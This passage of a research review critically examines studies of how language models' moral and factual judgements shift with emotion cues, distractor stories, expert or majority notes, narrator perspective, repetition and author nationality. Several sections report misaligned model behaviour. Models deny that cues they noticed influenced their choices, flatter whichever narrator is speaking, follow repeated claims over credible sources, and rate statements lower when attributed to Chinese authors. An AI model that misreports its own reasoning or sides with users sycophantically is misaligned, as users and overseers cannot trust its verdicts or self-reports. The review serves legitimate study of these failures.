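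Adding an emotion to a claim of entitlement mostly should not change the moral facts, because being angry doesn't make anyone more or less deserving of a birthday dinner. In the everyday situations it may change them, because one of the templates, "Out of [emotion]", gives a motive. A parent who cuts off a daughter's internet out of compassion has a different reason from one who does it out of anger, and many people think reasons affect whether an act is acceptable.

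Remorse fits this reading. Although it is a negative emotion, it tended to raise the ratings given by the models, and it raised those given by all four human volunteers in the study. A narrator who feels remorse recognises that something was wrong, and it seems no stranger for a model to treat that as mitigating than for a person to do so.

The rating prompt may have enlarged the effect by encouraging the model to find a difference. Although the instructions asked for independent ratings, the model received all three versions together, had to compare each emotional version with the original, and was told to consider how much the emotion changed acceptability. The results show what these models do when a prompt draws attention to emotion, and the effect could be smaller when a user mentions a feeling in passing.

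Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' pattern, but they tested only four volunteers, too few to establish how people respond. The volunteers rated 100 situations, and their average rating rose slightly with both positive emotions (by 0.20) and negative ones (by 0.25). One volunteer's ratings rose by 0.85 with negative emotions. Without that person, the average rise with negative emotions would have been about 0.04.

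### Adding an unrelated story

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* comes closer to keeping the facts the same, because the material it adds is unrelated to the dilemma. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. They excluded extreme events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

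In the first experiment, the model read a text and then chose between two actions. One prompt describes waking beside a lake on a camping trip, then continues, "Later, you are a computer programmer" who has found a security flaw. The model must choose between reporting the flaw and exploiting it to cause accidents. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly and averaged them over both orders of the options. The table shows the average probability of the action that follows a moral rule, in cases with a clearly better option.

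| Model | No added text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's score fell by nearly 30 points after unpleasant text, the paper's most dramatic result, but neutral text alone lowered it by about 20. Most of the drop came from putting any story before the question, and only about 9 points came from the story being unpleasant. Qwen is a better example of an emotional effect, because neutral text left its score almost unchanged and unpleasant text lowered it by 12 points. GPT-4.1's score barely changed. Images had a similarly small effect on Gemma, the only model the researchers tested with them.

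Reasoning helped more here than it did with the Reddit posts. In a smaller test of 50 scenarios, Qwen chose the better action with a probability of 88.0% after an unpleasant text, and 98.2% when it could reason first. This may be because a model can work out that a bad smell doesn't excuse causing accidents, whereas the Reddit disputes had no obvious answer to find.

In the second experiment, models gave verdicts on 250 Reddit posts. Every model said "everyone sucks here" more often after unpleasant texts, and the researchers conclude that such texts make models more disapproving. However, their figures suggest that two of the models became less disapproving. The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator, alone or with others, fell from 79.6% to 53.6% for Llama and from 52.4% to 19.6% for Qwen after unpleasant texts. Neutral texts also lowered it, to 64.1% for Llama and 26.1% for Qwen. Gemma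 became harsher, with its share rising from 16.4% to 25.3%, and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change.

The texts added no facts about the disputes, but they did interfere with the task instructions. The unrelated story was in the system prompt, where a paragraph about skiing down a sunny mountain was followed by "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas." This could confuse a small model, regardless of any mood the skiing might convey.

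The first experiment is ambiguous in a different way, because it asks what "you" would do. In one reasoning trace, Qwen wrote that a bad experience with a roommate "might influence their decision". It was predicting how an irritable person would behave, which is a sensible way to read a story about one. A lower score on that question therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's judgement of what is right had changed.

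### When the retelling is a new case

A defender of the models could give the same reply to nearly every result here. People learn from how a story is told as well as from what it reports, so a model that ignored tone, motive and perspective would interpret stories poorly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva partly agree, conceding that a retelling can change what a reader infers about the narrator.

The objection that a retelling conveys new information is strong for confessions and motives, moderate for changes of narrator, and weak for details such as warm weather or a camping trip. If a retelling does convey new information, good readers should mostly respond to it in the same direction. But the edits moved GPT-4.1 from "no one at fault" towards blaming the other party, and DeepSeek towards blaming everyone. The models may have drawn different inferences from the same hints, as people sometimes do,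 but the verdict a user gets would still depend on which model read the story.

One response is to allow only edits that can't add information. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) rewords 14 dilemmas into logically equivalent forms and measures how consistently models answer, without assuming a correct answer. Another response is to vary context on purpose. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies features known to change people's judgements and averages over equivalent prompt formats.

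Researchers could also test the objection by asking a model about the facts before asking for its verdict. For the tea case, they might ask how likely the boyfriend is to pressure his girlfriend again, and whether he respects her right to choose. If the model's answers change along with its verdict, it has probably treated the new sentence as evidence, and researchers can then judge whether that inference was a good one. If it gives the same answers about him in both versions but blames him in only one, the objection fails.

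## Moral questions with the opinion of an expert, a majority or a user added

A report that other people blamed the narrator moved verdicts further than any other persuasion cue in the Reddit study. Kim and Flanigan tested reports of this kind on a much larger scale in June 2026. They began each question with a short note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or a majority favoured one of the two options.

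The study used 2,000 moral questions from four parts of the ETHICS benchmark and 1,000 factual questions from two other benchmarks, adding a note with an expert or majority opinion to each. In the strongest expert note, award-winning authorities call one option the only correct answer. In the strongest majority note, respondents chose it by a near-unanimous consensus. Each note also had a medium and a weak form, could point towards or away from the benchmark's answer, and appeared under three system prompts. This gave 36 versions of each question and a total of 972,000 responses from nine models.

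The harmful compliance rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model changes when the note points to the wrong option. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the note points to the right one. "Correct" again means in agreement with the benchmark's label. Kim and Flanigan divide the beneficial rate by the harmful rate. A ratio of 2 means that a model follows good advice at twice the rate of bad advice, and a ratio of 1 means that it follows both at the same rate. The table shows the results for strong notes under the ordinary system prompt.

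| Model | Factual ratio | Moral accuracy without a note | Moral harmful rate | Moral beneficial rate | Moral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.26 | 48.6% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.43 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.43 | 49.4% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 50.3% | 38.2% | 36.5% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 52.1% | 67.9% | 62.2% | 0.92 |
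| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.05 | 53.4% | 11.5% | 12.5% | 1.11 |
| Mistral 24B | 2.25 | 49.8% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 49.7% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 1.12 |
| Average | 1.58 | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. The factual ratio averages 1.58 across the nine models, but three have ratios below 1, and GPT-4o's 3.26 raises the average considerably. Dividing the average beneficial rate by the average harmful rate gives only 1.26. The difference between the factual and moral ratios only just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

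The moral ratios, by contrast, are all close to 1. But the models agreed with the moral labels only about half the time, as they would by guessing, so these ratios are not strong evidence.

### How chance accuracy produces a ratio of 1

Both rates describe what happens when a note contradicts the model's first answer. They differ only in which questions they cover. The rate for misleading notes covers questions where the first answer matches the label, and the rate for helpful notes covers questions where it doesn't.

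Suppose the labels had nothing to do with the questions, as if someone had tossed a coin for each one. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a model abandons its first answer to question $i$ when a note contradicts it. The harmful rate is the average of $q_i$ over the questions where the coin happened to match the model's answer, and the beneficial rate is the average over the rest. Because the coin sorts the questions at random, both averages are about the same as the overall average:

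$$A = \frac{E[q_i \mid \text{label differs}]}{E[q_i \mid \text{label matches}]} \approx \frac{E[q_i]}{E[q_i]} = 1$$

This is true however good the model's judgement is. An ideal model might change its answer on 400 of the 2,000 questions, all of them cases where its first answer was wrong, and keep it on the rest. The coin puts about 200 of the 400 in each half, so both rates are 20% and the ratio is 1. If a model follows every note, both rates are 100% and the ratio is also 1.

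Kim and Flanigan give only the combined accuracy, so an average of 50% could instead come from a mix of categories with good labels and categories with reversed ones. The ratio would still be near 1, because a reversed label turns every helpful note into a misleading one, and the two kinds of category would roughly cancel out. There is some sign that the labels aren't completely arbitrary, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B followed misleading notes about six points more often than helpful ones, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

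Kim and Flanigan treat the chance-level accuracy as a finding in itself. They say models lack a stable reference point for moral questions and so have nothing to check social pressure against. This explanation would be reasonable if models were generally unable to answer ETHICS questions.

### What models usually score on ETHICS

Language models can usually answer moral questions of this kind well. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* that GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's label on 96% of individual justice items, 92.5% of deontology items (which concern duties and excuses) and 95% of short commonsense stories. For virtue ethics, *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that GPT-4 reached 93.7% without worked examples. Kim and Flanigan used the same four categories.

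Kim and Flanigan tested nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-4. In their experiment, GPT-4o scored 48.6% and GPT-4o-mini 47.9% on moral questions as a whole. The same two models scored 94.3% and 91.4% on the commonsense part of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS.

The comparison is inexact because Rodionov and colleagues tested only 50 to 100 items or groups of items per category, asked what a normal American would think, and included up to 50 worked examples in their justice prompts. The virtue score is also less impressive than it looks, because ETHICS pairs each scenario with one fitting trait and four unfitting ones, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Wording also affected accuracy, which fell from 95% to 78% when Rodionov and colleagues asked whether a short story's author did the right thing instead of whether the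 act was acceptable.

Some of the labels are debatable too. ETHICS labels the statement "I deserve a new hotel room because the other one had one bug" as reasonable. GPT-4 gave a different answer, and as Rodionov and colleagues point out, the right answer probably depends on whether the insect is a housefly or a bedbug. Debatable labels and awkward wording would probably lower a model's accuracy somewhat, but they seem unlikely to explain why nine quite different models scored within four points of chance.

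It seems more likely that something went wrong when Kim and Flanigan converted the items into questions with options A and B. They report in their appendix that each letter was correct half the time, but they don't print a complete moral question. They do quote a model's reasoning about one, which concludes that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable and picks option A. They list this as a case of giving in to a misleading note, so the label must have been option B, presumably "unacceptable". That label looks wrong unless the full question included a detail that justifies it, such as that the boss was shredding evidence.

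### What the robustness checks leave standing

Kim and Flanigan checked whether ambiguous questions could explain their result. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer, and the moral ratio was 0.94, still near 1.

This check removes questions that divide the models, but not questions with faulty labels. The reported counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions passed the check. If nine models were guessing independently, they would agree this closely on only about 18% of questions, or about 360. So the models weren't guessing at random, yet their answers to these questions matched the labels only 51% of the time. On factual questions that passed the same check, 78% of answers matched.

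This could happen in at least two ways. The models may have agreed about the moral issue while the labels were on the wrong options, or the questions may have been so unclear that most models defaulted to the same letter. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, abandoned 67.9% of its correct factual answers but only 11.5% of its correct moral ones, which would make sense if it gave the same letter to nearly every moral question regardless of the note's content.

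Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to explain why models give up moral answers. Among answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9, the harmful rate was 41.2% for moral questions and 19.3% for factual ones. Kim and Flanigan describe this analysis as exploratory, because it covers only seven models and the difference was not statistically significant. Moral answers with a probability below 0.5 had a harmful rate of only 19.6%, although one would expect the least certain answers to be the easiest to change. This may be because different models supplied most of the answers at each level of confidence.

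The ratio was also stable across weak, medium and strong notes, at 1.06 overall. This rules out a problem with one particular template, but not faulty labels, which would affect every strength of note in the same way.

Even the factual ratio may not show that models can tell good advice from bad. The harmful rate for factual questions fell from 57.7% for the least confident answers to 19.3% for the most confident. If models are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, as seems likely, a note will change wrong answers more easily even when the model cannot tell whether the note is right. A better test would use moral questions that models answer well without a note, and compare right and wrong answers given with the same confidence.

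A simpler result still holds because it doesn't depend on the labels. When a strong note contradicted a model's moral answer, the model gave up that answer about 37% of the time. Expert notes had slightly more influence than majority notes, with harmful and beneficial rates of 40.2% and 38.8%, compared with 34.3% and 34.6%. The expert note is also worded more absolutely, so this gap doesn't show that models find experts more credible. If the questions were unclear, following the note was a sensible guess. Kim and Flanigan also don't report how often answers change without a note, so some of these changes may not be due to the notes.

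### The same cue pointed both ways

In a 2026 audit that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Blandfort and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by measuring how much models' choices change when the same cue favours each option in turn. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning.

In the main task, a rescue dilemma, a model chose which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness, and had between one and ten members. The cues included a user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one group), a survey in which people favoured that group, an emotional appeal, a vague rumour about what people prefer, and a claim about what a thoughtful assistant would do. They also included an instruction to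 play a member of the group, and three worked examples in which that group was chosen despite being smaller.

They ran the same audit on two existing benchmarks. BBQ tests for stereotypes, and they used its questions about age and income, removing the "unknown" answer so that models had to pick a group. DailyDilemmas presents everyday choices between values, and for this benchmark they wrote cues in favour of a value instead of naming an option.

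| Measure | Rescue dilemma | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in choice rate, in percentage points | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Neutral conditions that were easier to push one way | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

These shifts are 5 to 14 times as large as the differences between two runs without a cue, so they are very unlikely to be noise. Some shifts were far larger than average. In one BBQ condition, DeepSeek chose a given age group 47% of the time without a cue, and either 2% or 95% of the time after one sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do.

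BBQ has little to do with moral verdicts, since a forced guess about which person fits a description isn't a judgement of right and wrong. The rescue dilemma is closer to a moral question, although the model has to say which outcome it would "prefer", not which choice is right. A user's preference might be a reasonable tie-breaker between groups of the same size that differ only in handedness, but it is a much worse reason to let six people die instead of five.

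The second row of the table covers conditions in which the model chose each group about equally often without a cue. All of these conditions would pass a standard test for bias. But in around 40% of them on both the rescue dilemma and BBQ, cues shifted the model's choices significantly more easily towards one group than the other. After a correction for the number of tests, the figures were 43.0% and 28.6% respectively. The strength of a model's preference without a cue explained at most 17% of the variation in how unequally it responded to cues favouring each group.

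Responding more strongly to cues in one direction isn't always a defect. On BBQ questions about negative traits, models picked the low-income person 68% of the time, and cues against this stereotype moved them more than cues in favour of it. Most people would probably want cues that correct a model's bias to have more effect than cues that reinforce it.

### When an expert's preference backfires

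Blandfort and colleagues tested an expert cue in a small pilot using GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but not in their main experiments. In an emergency scenario, the model chose between treating patients who had come by private ambulance from a residential community and patients who had walked over from a bus terminal. The cue was a preference expressed by the chief of emergency medicine. Two other scenarios used a public survey and an office's past practice as cues.

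| Choice | Cue | No cue | Cue against this choice | Cue for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients who came on foot first | Medical chief's preference | 47% | 88% | 81% |
| Evacuate the wealthier area first | Public survey | 14% | 33% | 48% |
| Process visa applicants affiliated with a church first | Office's past practice | 89% | 98% | 11% |

The model's support for the patients on foot rose from 47% to 81% when the chief preferred them, and rose even further when the chief preferred the others. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like deference to an expert. The model may have treated any mention of a preference as a sign that wealth was influencing the decision, and compensated by helping the poorer group. The visa scenario fits this explanation, since both cues pushed the model away from whichever group the office had favoured in the past.

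GPT-5.2 is unusual, however, because about three quarters of its significant effects in the rescue dilemma and BBQ backfired when it ran without reasoning. DeepSeek's effects hardly ever backfired. The emergency and visa results are also based on only 35 comparisons each. Across all the models, surveys and rumours backfired most often, and role-play and worked examples least often.

When models wrote out their reasoning, backfires often came with remarks about fairness or discrimination. A model that treats "people preferred saving the rich" as a warning of prejudice is responding to the cue's content rather than ignoring it. That response may be a good one, but users can't rely on it because the same sentence pushes another model in the intended direction.

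### Denying the influence

After some trials, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and, if so, whether this had affected its choice. In 78% of trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but said it had no effect. The researchers describe this as an inconsistency between what models say and how they choose.

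A model that denies a cue influenced its answer can still be right about a single trial. Suppose a cue meant to help the young makes the model save them in 30% of trials instead of 50%. The model then saves the old in 70% of trials, but it would have saved them in 50% without the cue. If the cue never switched a choice from the old to the young, it made no difference in about five out of seven of the trials where the model saved the old. The change in the average doesn't show which answers the cue changed, and the model can't rerun a trial without the cue to find out.

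The denials do show that asking a model whether it was influenced is a poor way to find out. A user who is told "that didn't affect my choice" learns little about whether the choice is stable. The rate of denial also varies between models. GPT-5.2 denied an effect in 75% of its BBQ backfires and 83% of its backfires on the rescue dilemma. DeepSeek backfired much less often and admitted the influence in 92% of its few cases.

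### Reasoning changes which cues work

Switching reasoning on reduced the effects of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65% on the rescue dilemma, but by only 5% to 26% on BBQ. It made the three worked examples more than three times as influential on both tasks.

The reasoning traces suggest why. Models tended to dismiss a user's wish as irrelevant to who should live, but treated worked examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. Grok, for instance, noticed that the examples kept favouring right-handed people and looked for a reason why they might be more valuable. This is disturbing in a decision about who lives, but a user who gives three solved examples usually wants the pattern continued. Grok may have been following instructions without coming to value right-handed people more.

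Kim and Flanigan found that brief reasoning before the answer made most models defer to expert and majority notes more often. Given the doubts about Kim and Flanigan's moral questions, it isn't clear that the two studies disagree.

### Siding with whoever is telling the story

A user's opinion can also influence a verdict even if unstated, because people who describe a quarrel usually hope to hear that they were right. Telling such a user "you did nothing wrong" could be sycophancy or an honest judgement. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by giving the model each side of the same conflict in separate conversations.

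The study took 1,591 Reddit posts whose narrators the forum had judged not at fault, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. Each tested model had to answer "YTA" (the narrator is at fault) or "NTA" (not at fault). A model's moral sycophancy score is the share of conflicts in which it answers "NTA" to both narrators. The average across 11 models was 48%. In one pair, GPT-4o answered "NTA" to a narrator who refused to help her mother after being told "you know nothing", and also to the mother, who had called her daughter young and stupid.

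The design has a clear advantage over asking whether models agree with Reddit. A model with unusual but consistent values might often disagree with the forum, but it should still blame the same person in both versions. The measure also needs no other model to interpret the answers, whereas ELEPHANT's other measures rely on GPT-4o to judge free-text replies. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of two human annotators. GPT-4o classified 53% of a sample of replies as accepting the user's framing uncritically, while the annotators classified 31% and 36% that way.

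Clearing both sides isn't always inconsistent, though, because the two narrators may be asking about different acts. In one of Klem and Peters' examples, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out. A reader could reasonably answer no to both. The mother also calls it a "much-needed" night out, which makes her more sympathetic than she was in the original post.

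A high score could also come from general leniency. If a model cleared 70% of all narrators, and its answers to the two versions were unrelated, it would clear both sides 49% of the time. This would still be a problem for users who needed to hear that they were wrong, but the model wouldn't be favouring the person it was talking to. Asking about the same acts in the third person would help distinguish leniency from favouritism, because a lenient model should clear people in that version too.

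Newer models have very different scores, and the score depends on how people access the model. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters tested four models on 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs, using both the programming interface (API) that developers and researchers use and the websites that ordinary users visit.

| Model | Clears both sides, API | Clears both sides, website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
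| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

These differences are much larger than the random variation between runs. In three runs on the websites, 91.4% of pairs got the same classification every time. Companies may add instructions to the prompts on their websites, perhaps to make the chatbot warmer, but the study couldn't identify the cause. Klem and Peters cite a review that found 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through the API. For three of these four models, API testing would make the website version look more impartial than it is.

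They suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect the value placed on social harmony in China, where the company develops its models. This explanation seems weak because the same company offers both versions. A score of 82.3% also means that DeepSeek cleared at least 82.3% of narrators on each side, so a strong tendency to answer "NTA" through the API could account for most of it.

*The Moral Cost of Agreement* (Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2026) examines the more direct case in which users state their own moral rating. It reports that strongly positive ratings produced little sycophancy and sometimes moved models' judgements in the opposite direction. Similarly, in the Reddit study, narrators who said they had done nothing wrong received slightly harsher verdicts. Models seem more likely to side with a user who tells a sympathetic story than with one who insists on being right,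 although no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Objecting more than once

In all these experiments, the model receives an opinion once, but a user who dislikes a verdict can object repeatedly. *FIGS* (2026) tests for sycophancy over several turns, which researchers usually understand as weakening an earlier judgement under pressure. It tries not to penalise empathy, since a model can acknowledge that a user is hurt and still maintain that the user was wrong. Cold replies can avoid sycophancy but still be inadequate. When the language model GPT-5.6-Luna wrote replies meant to score as low as possible on three of ELEPHANT's measures, they counted as free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user appropriate validation.

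No published experiment seems to repeat a single objection to a moral verdict over several turns. Klem and Peters describe a study by Kirgis and colleagues that used 20-turn conversations, but it scored overt praise, not changes of verdict.

Such an experiment would need controls. Suppose a model's first answer is that Marta was wrong to change the lock, and the user replies five times, "I still don't think she did anything wrong." If the model then changes its verdict, the cause might be the user's opinion or the repeated challenge itself, which could suggest that the first answer was unsatisfactory. In a second conversation, the user could repeat a neutral question such as "What is your verdict now?", and in a third, insist that the model's first verdict was too lenient.

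The first objection might be slight evidence about the act if the user has thought about it carefully. The next four, like the engineer's repeated report about the laundry machines, add almost nothing unless they come with a reason. If a model keeps its judgement after the first objection but changes it after the fifth, it is probably responding to the user's persistence.

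## Claims attributed to different sources and repeated in the prompt

Researchers have tested repetition more directly with factual claims. They checked whether stating a claim twice in the prompt is enough to increase its influence on a model, and whether the repeated claim can then outweigh a claim from a more credible source. Most of this evidence concerns facts such as birth dates and exam answers. The study closest to moral judgement measured how far models agree with opinions on contested topics, not how they judge acts.

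### Which birth date the model picks

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the parameters. The models read two tables about an invented person, place or thing. The two tables about "Sarah Kim", for example, give the same profession and eye colour, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model has to choose a date. It can't have learned the answer in training because Sarah Kim doesn't exist, and neither date is more plausible.

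The prompt then names an invented source for each table. This could be a government office (the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), a newspaper, a private individual, or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers read the model's probabilities for answers A and B, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

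Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.60 when the prompt names no sources, perhaps because it tends to favour the first option. When the prompt credits 1986 to the registry and 1987 to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.75. The source preference is the difference, 0.15 in favour of the registry. Subtracting the first probability keeps a bias towards the first option from being counted as a preference for the registry. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results over 7,440 pairs.

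The measure probably understates some preferences, because when a model already gives the first option a probability of 0.98, that probability can barely rise. Models with a stronger bias towards one position did tend to show weaker source preferences.

Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions. Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just choosing the larger number. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

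All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", but that phrase may act as a warning. When the researchers used a table that mentioned no source instead, almost every model still preferred a table attributed to an institution, but only some preferred one attributed to an individual.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an imperfect substitute for this test. The researchers asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons its answer significantly contradicted the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

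When two tables contradict each other and neither has a source, the best answer is surely that nobody can tell. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only one gave it a probability above 50%. So the forced choice doesn't fully explain why these models commit to an answer on so little evidence.

### A second copy and a second source

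The researchers then had social media, one of the least trusted kinds of source, outnumber a government office. They did this in three ways to separate the effect of adding a second source from the effect of showing the same text twice.

| What supports the social media date | Copies of the table | Users named | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each under a different user's name | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
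| Two identical tables, both under the same user's name | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |
| One table with both users' names in the heading | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |

The shift is the difference between the average source preference in that condition and the average in the ordinary comparison of one table with one other. If a model's preference changes from 10 points for the government to 20 points for social media, the shift is 30 points.

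When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred its date to the government's, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two users, the models kept their original preference for the government's date.

By a rough calculation, the number of sources mattered little. Adding a second user's name to a prompt that already contains two copies of the table increases the shift by about 4 points (33.90 − 30.04), while adding a second copy to a prompt that already names two users increases it by about 28 points (33.90 − 6.17).

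This is nearly the reverse of how the evidence should count, since repeating a claim adds support only when the second source is independent. The small effect of attributing one table to two users is easier to defend, because they may have written it together or one may have copied it from the other. The 30-point shift has no similar defence, because the prompt shows the same username above both copies.

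A model's preference for one source over another can also be weak before any repetition. Gemma 3 4B preferred the government to social media by only 3.4 points, and repetition shifted that preference by 33.2 points. Its preference for the government over an unnamed source was much larger, at 29.6 points, so for this model, whether a source was named mattered far more than whether it was the government or social media.

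Schuster and colleagues describe the result as a correlate of the illusory truth effect. The comparison is reasonable, but in the human experiments people rate a single statement that they have seen earlier, often without remembering where. Here, the prompt contains both copies of the repeated claim, and the model must choose between that claim and an incompatible one. In the simulated social media feeds of Bouleimen and colleagues, repetition raised Llama 3.1 8B's truth ratings by only 0.10 on a seven-point scale, yet the same model chose the repeated table's claim here. So repetition may affect which of two contradictory claims a model chooses even if it barely changes the model's rating of a repeated claim.

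One possible explanation is that models tend to copy whatever answer appears most often in the prompt. This helps when several documents agree independently, but it is a mistake when a search system has retrieved the same press release twice. Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" usually weakened the effect without restoring the original ranking. Retraining one small model reduced the effect much further.

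These questions are all factual, but many moral verdicts depend on facts. Marta's decision to change the lock looks better if the machines can't cope. If a model treats the resident's complaint as true because it appears three times, it may judge Marta more leniently while applying the same standard for what neighbours owe each other. The experiment measured only factual answers, so whether repetition influences moral verdicts in this way is an open question.

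### The same opinion from a person in China

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested opinions instead of facts. It used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large, all old models by late 2026. Each model wrote 50 short statements of "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, labour rights and the war in Ukraine. This gave 4,800 statements in total.

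Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. In one, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings. The attributions to people were always false, because models had written all the statements.

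When the prompt named no author, agreement averaged over 90%. The researchers see this as evidence that models from different countries hold similar views, but it may partly reflect a general tendency to agree. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, identify a bias towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt presents. That bias can't easily explain why a rating changes with the author, since the statement stays the same. But ratings this high have much more room to fall than to rise, so the experiment could easily miss a source that made models more favourable.

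All four models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a person from China. The table shows the change from the same statements without an author for the three topics in international politics (Taiwan's sovereignty, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza).

| Model | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) |
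| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek, the Chinese model, had the largest fall. Its agreement fell by an average of only 6.2 points across all 24 topics, and about half of that came from these three. On the other 21 topics, it fell by an average of about 3.6 points.

The results also differ greatly across the three topics. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on Gaza. If the topics count equally, agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points to produce the average. There was no visible effect on environmental topics, and on healthcare, statements attributed to American authors tended to get lower ratings, especially from Grok 2. A general bias against Chinese authors would not produce this pattern.

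Germani and Spitale give several examples in which the text was identical and only the description of the author changed.

| Position | Rated by | Credited to "a person" | Credited to a person from a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Ukraine deserves support against Russia | DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 15% (China) |
| The media should be independent | DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 20% (China) |
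| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (USA) |

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so they are more extreme than the averages, but the models' explanations are still informative. DeepSeek justified its 0% for the Taiwan statement by saying that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 objected that the healthcare proposal didn't match the American system, but an American who wants to change the system would propose something different from it.

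Germani and Spitale conclude that the models assume people share their government's position and then judge the text from that position. If so, the models were rating how well each statement fitted its supposed author rather than whether it was right. They also suggest that later training may have rewarded models for echoing official positions on sensitive topics. These explanations are hard to separate. For example, when DeepSeek rated another statement in favour of Taiwan's independence, its agreement was 50% when no author was given and 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek itself as the author. The model may have expected a Chinese system to support Beijing's view, or the mention of its own name may have led it to follow an official line.

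An author's nationality can matter to a factual report, since someone who lives in China may know more about working conditions there than an outsider does. But these statements didn't rely on the author's personal experience, and the arguments for Taiwan's independence are equally good or bad whoever makes them. If anything, people who contradict their own government at some risk to themselves are more likely to be sincere. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models in the Reddit study treated narrators' self-criticism as honest and their self-justification as suspect, which seems to be a similar rule. DeepSeek did the opposite when it marked down Chinese authors for departing from the official line.

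On topics such as LGBTQ+ rights and labour rights, agreeing with a political position is close to making a moral judgement, because the statements recommend how people should treat one another. On the human rights topics, DeepSeek again gave lower ratings to statements credited to a Chinese author. But the prompt asked for agreement with a whole paragraph, which could mix facts, policy and values, so a lower rating doesn't show which of these the model rejected.

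### When following a source is reasonable

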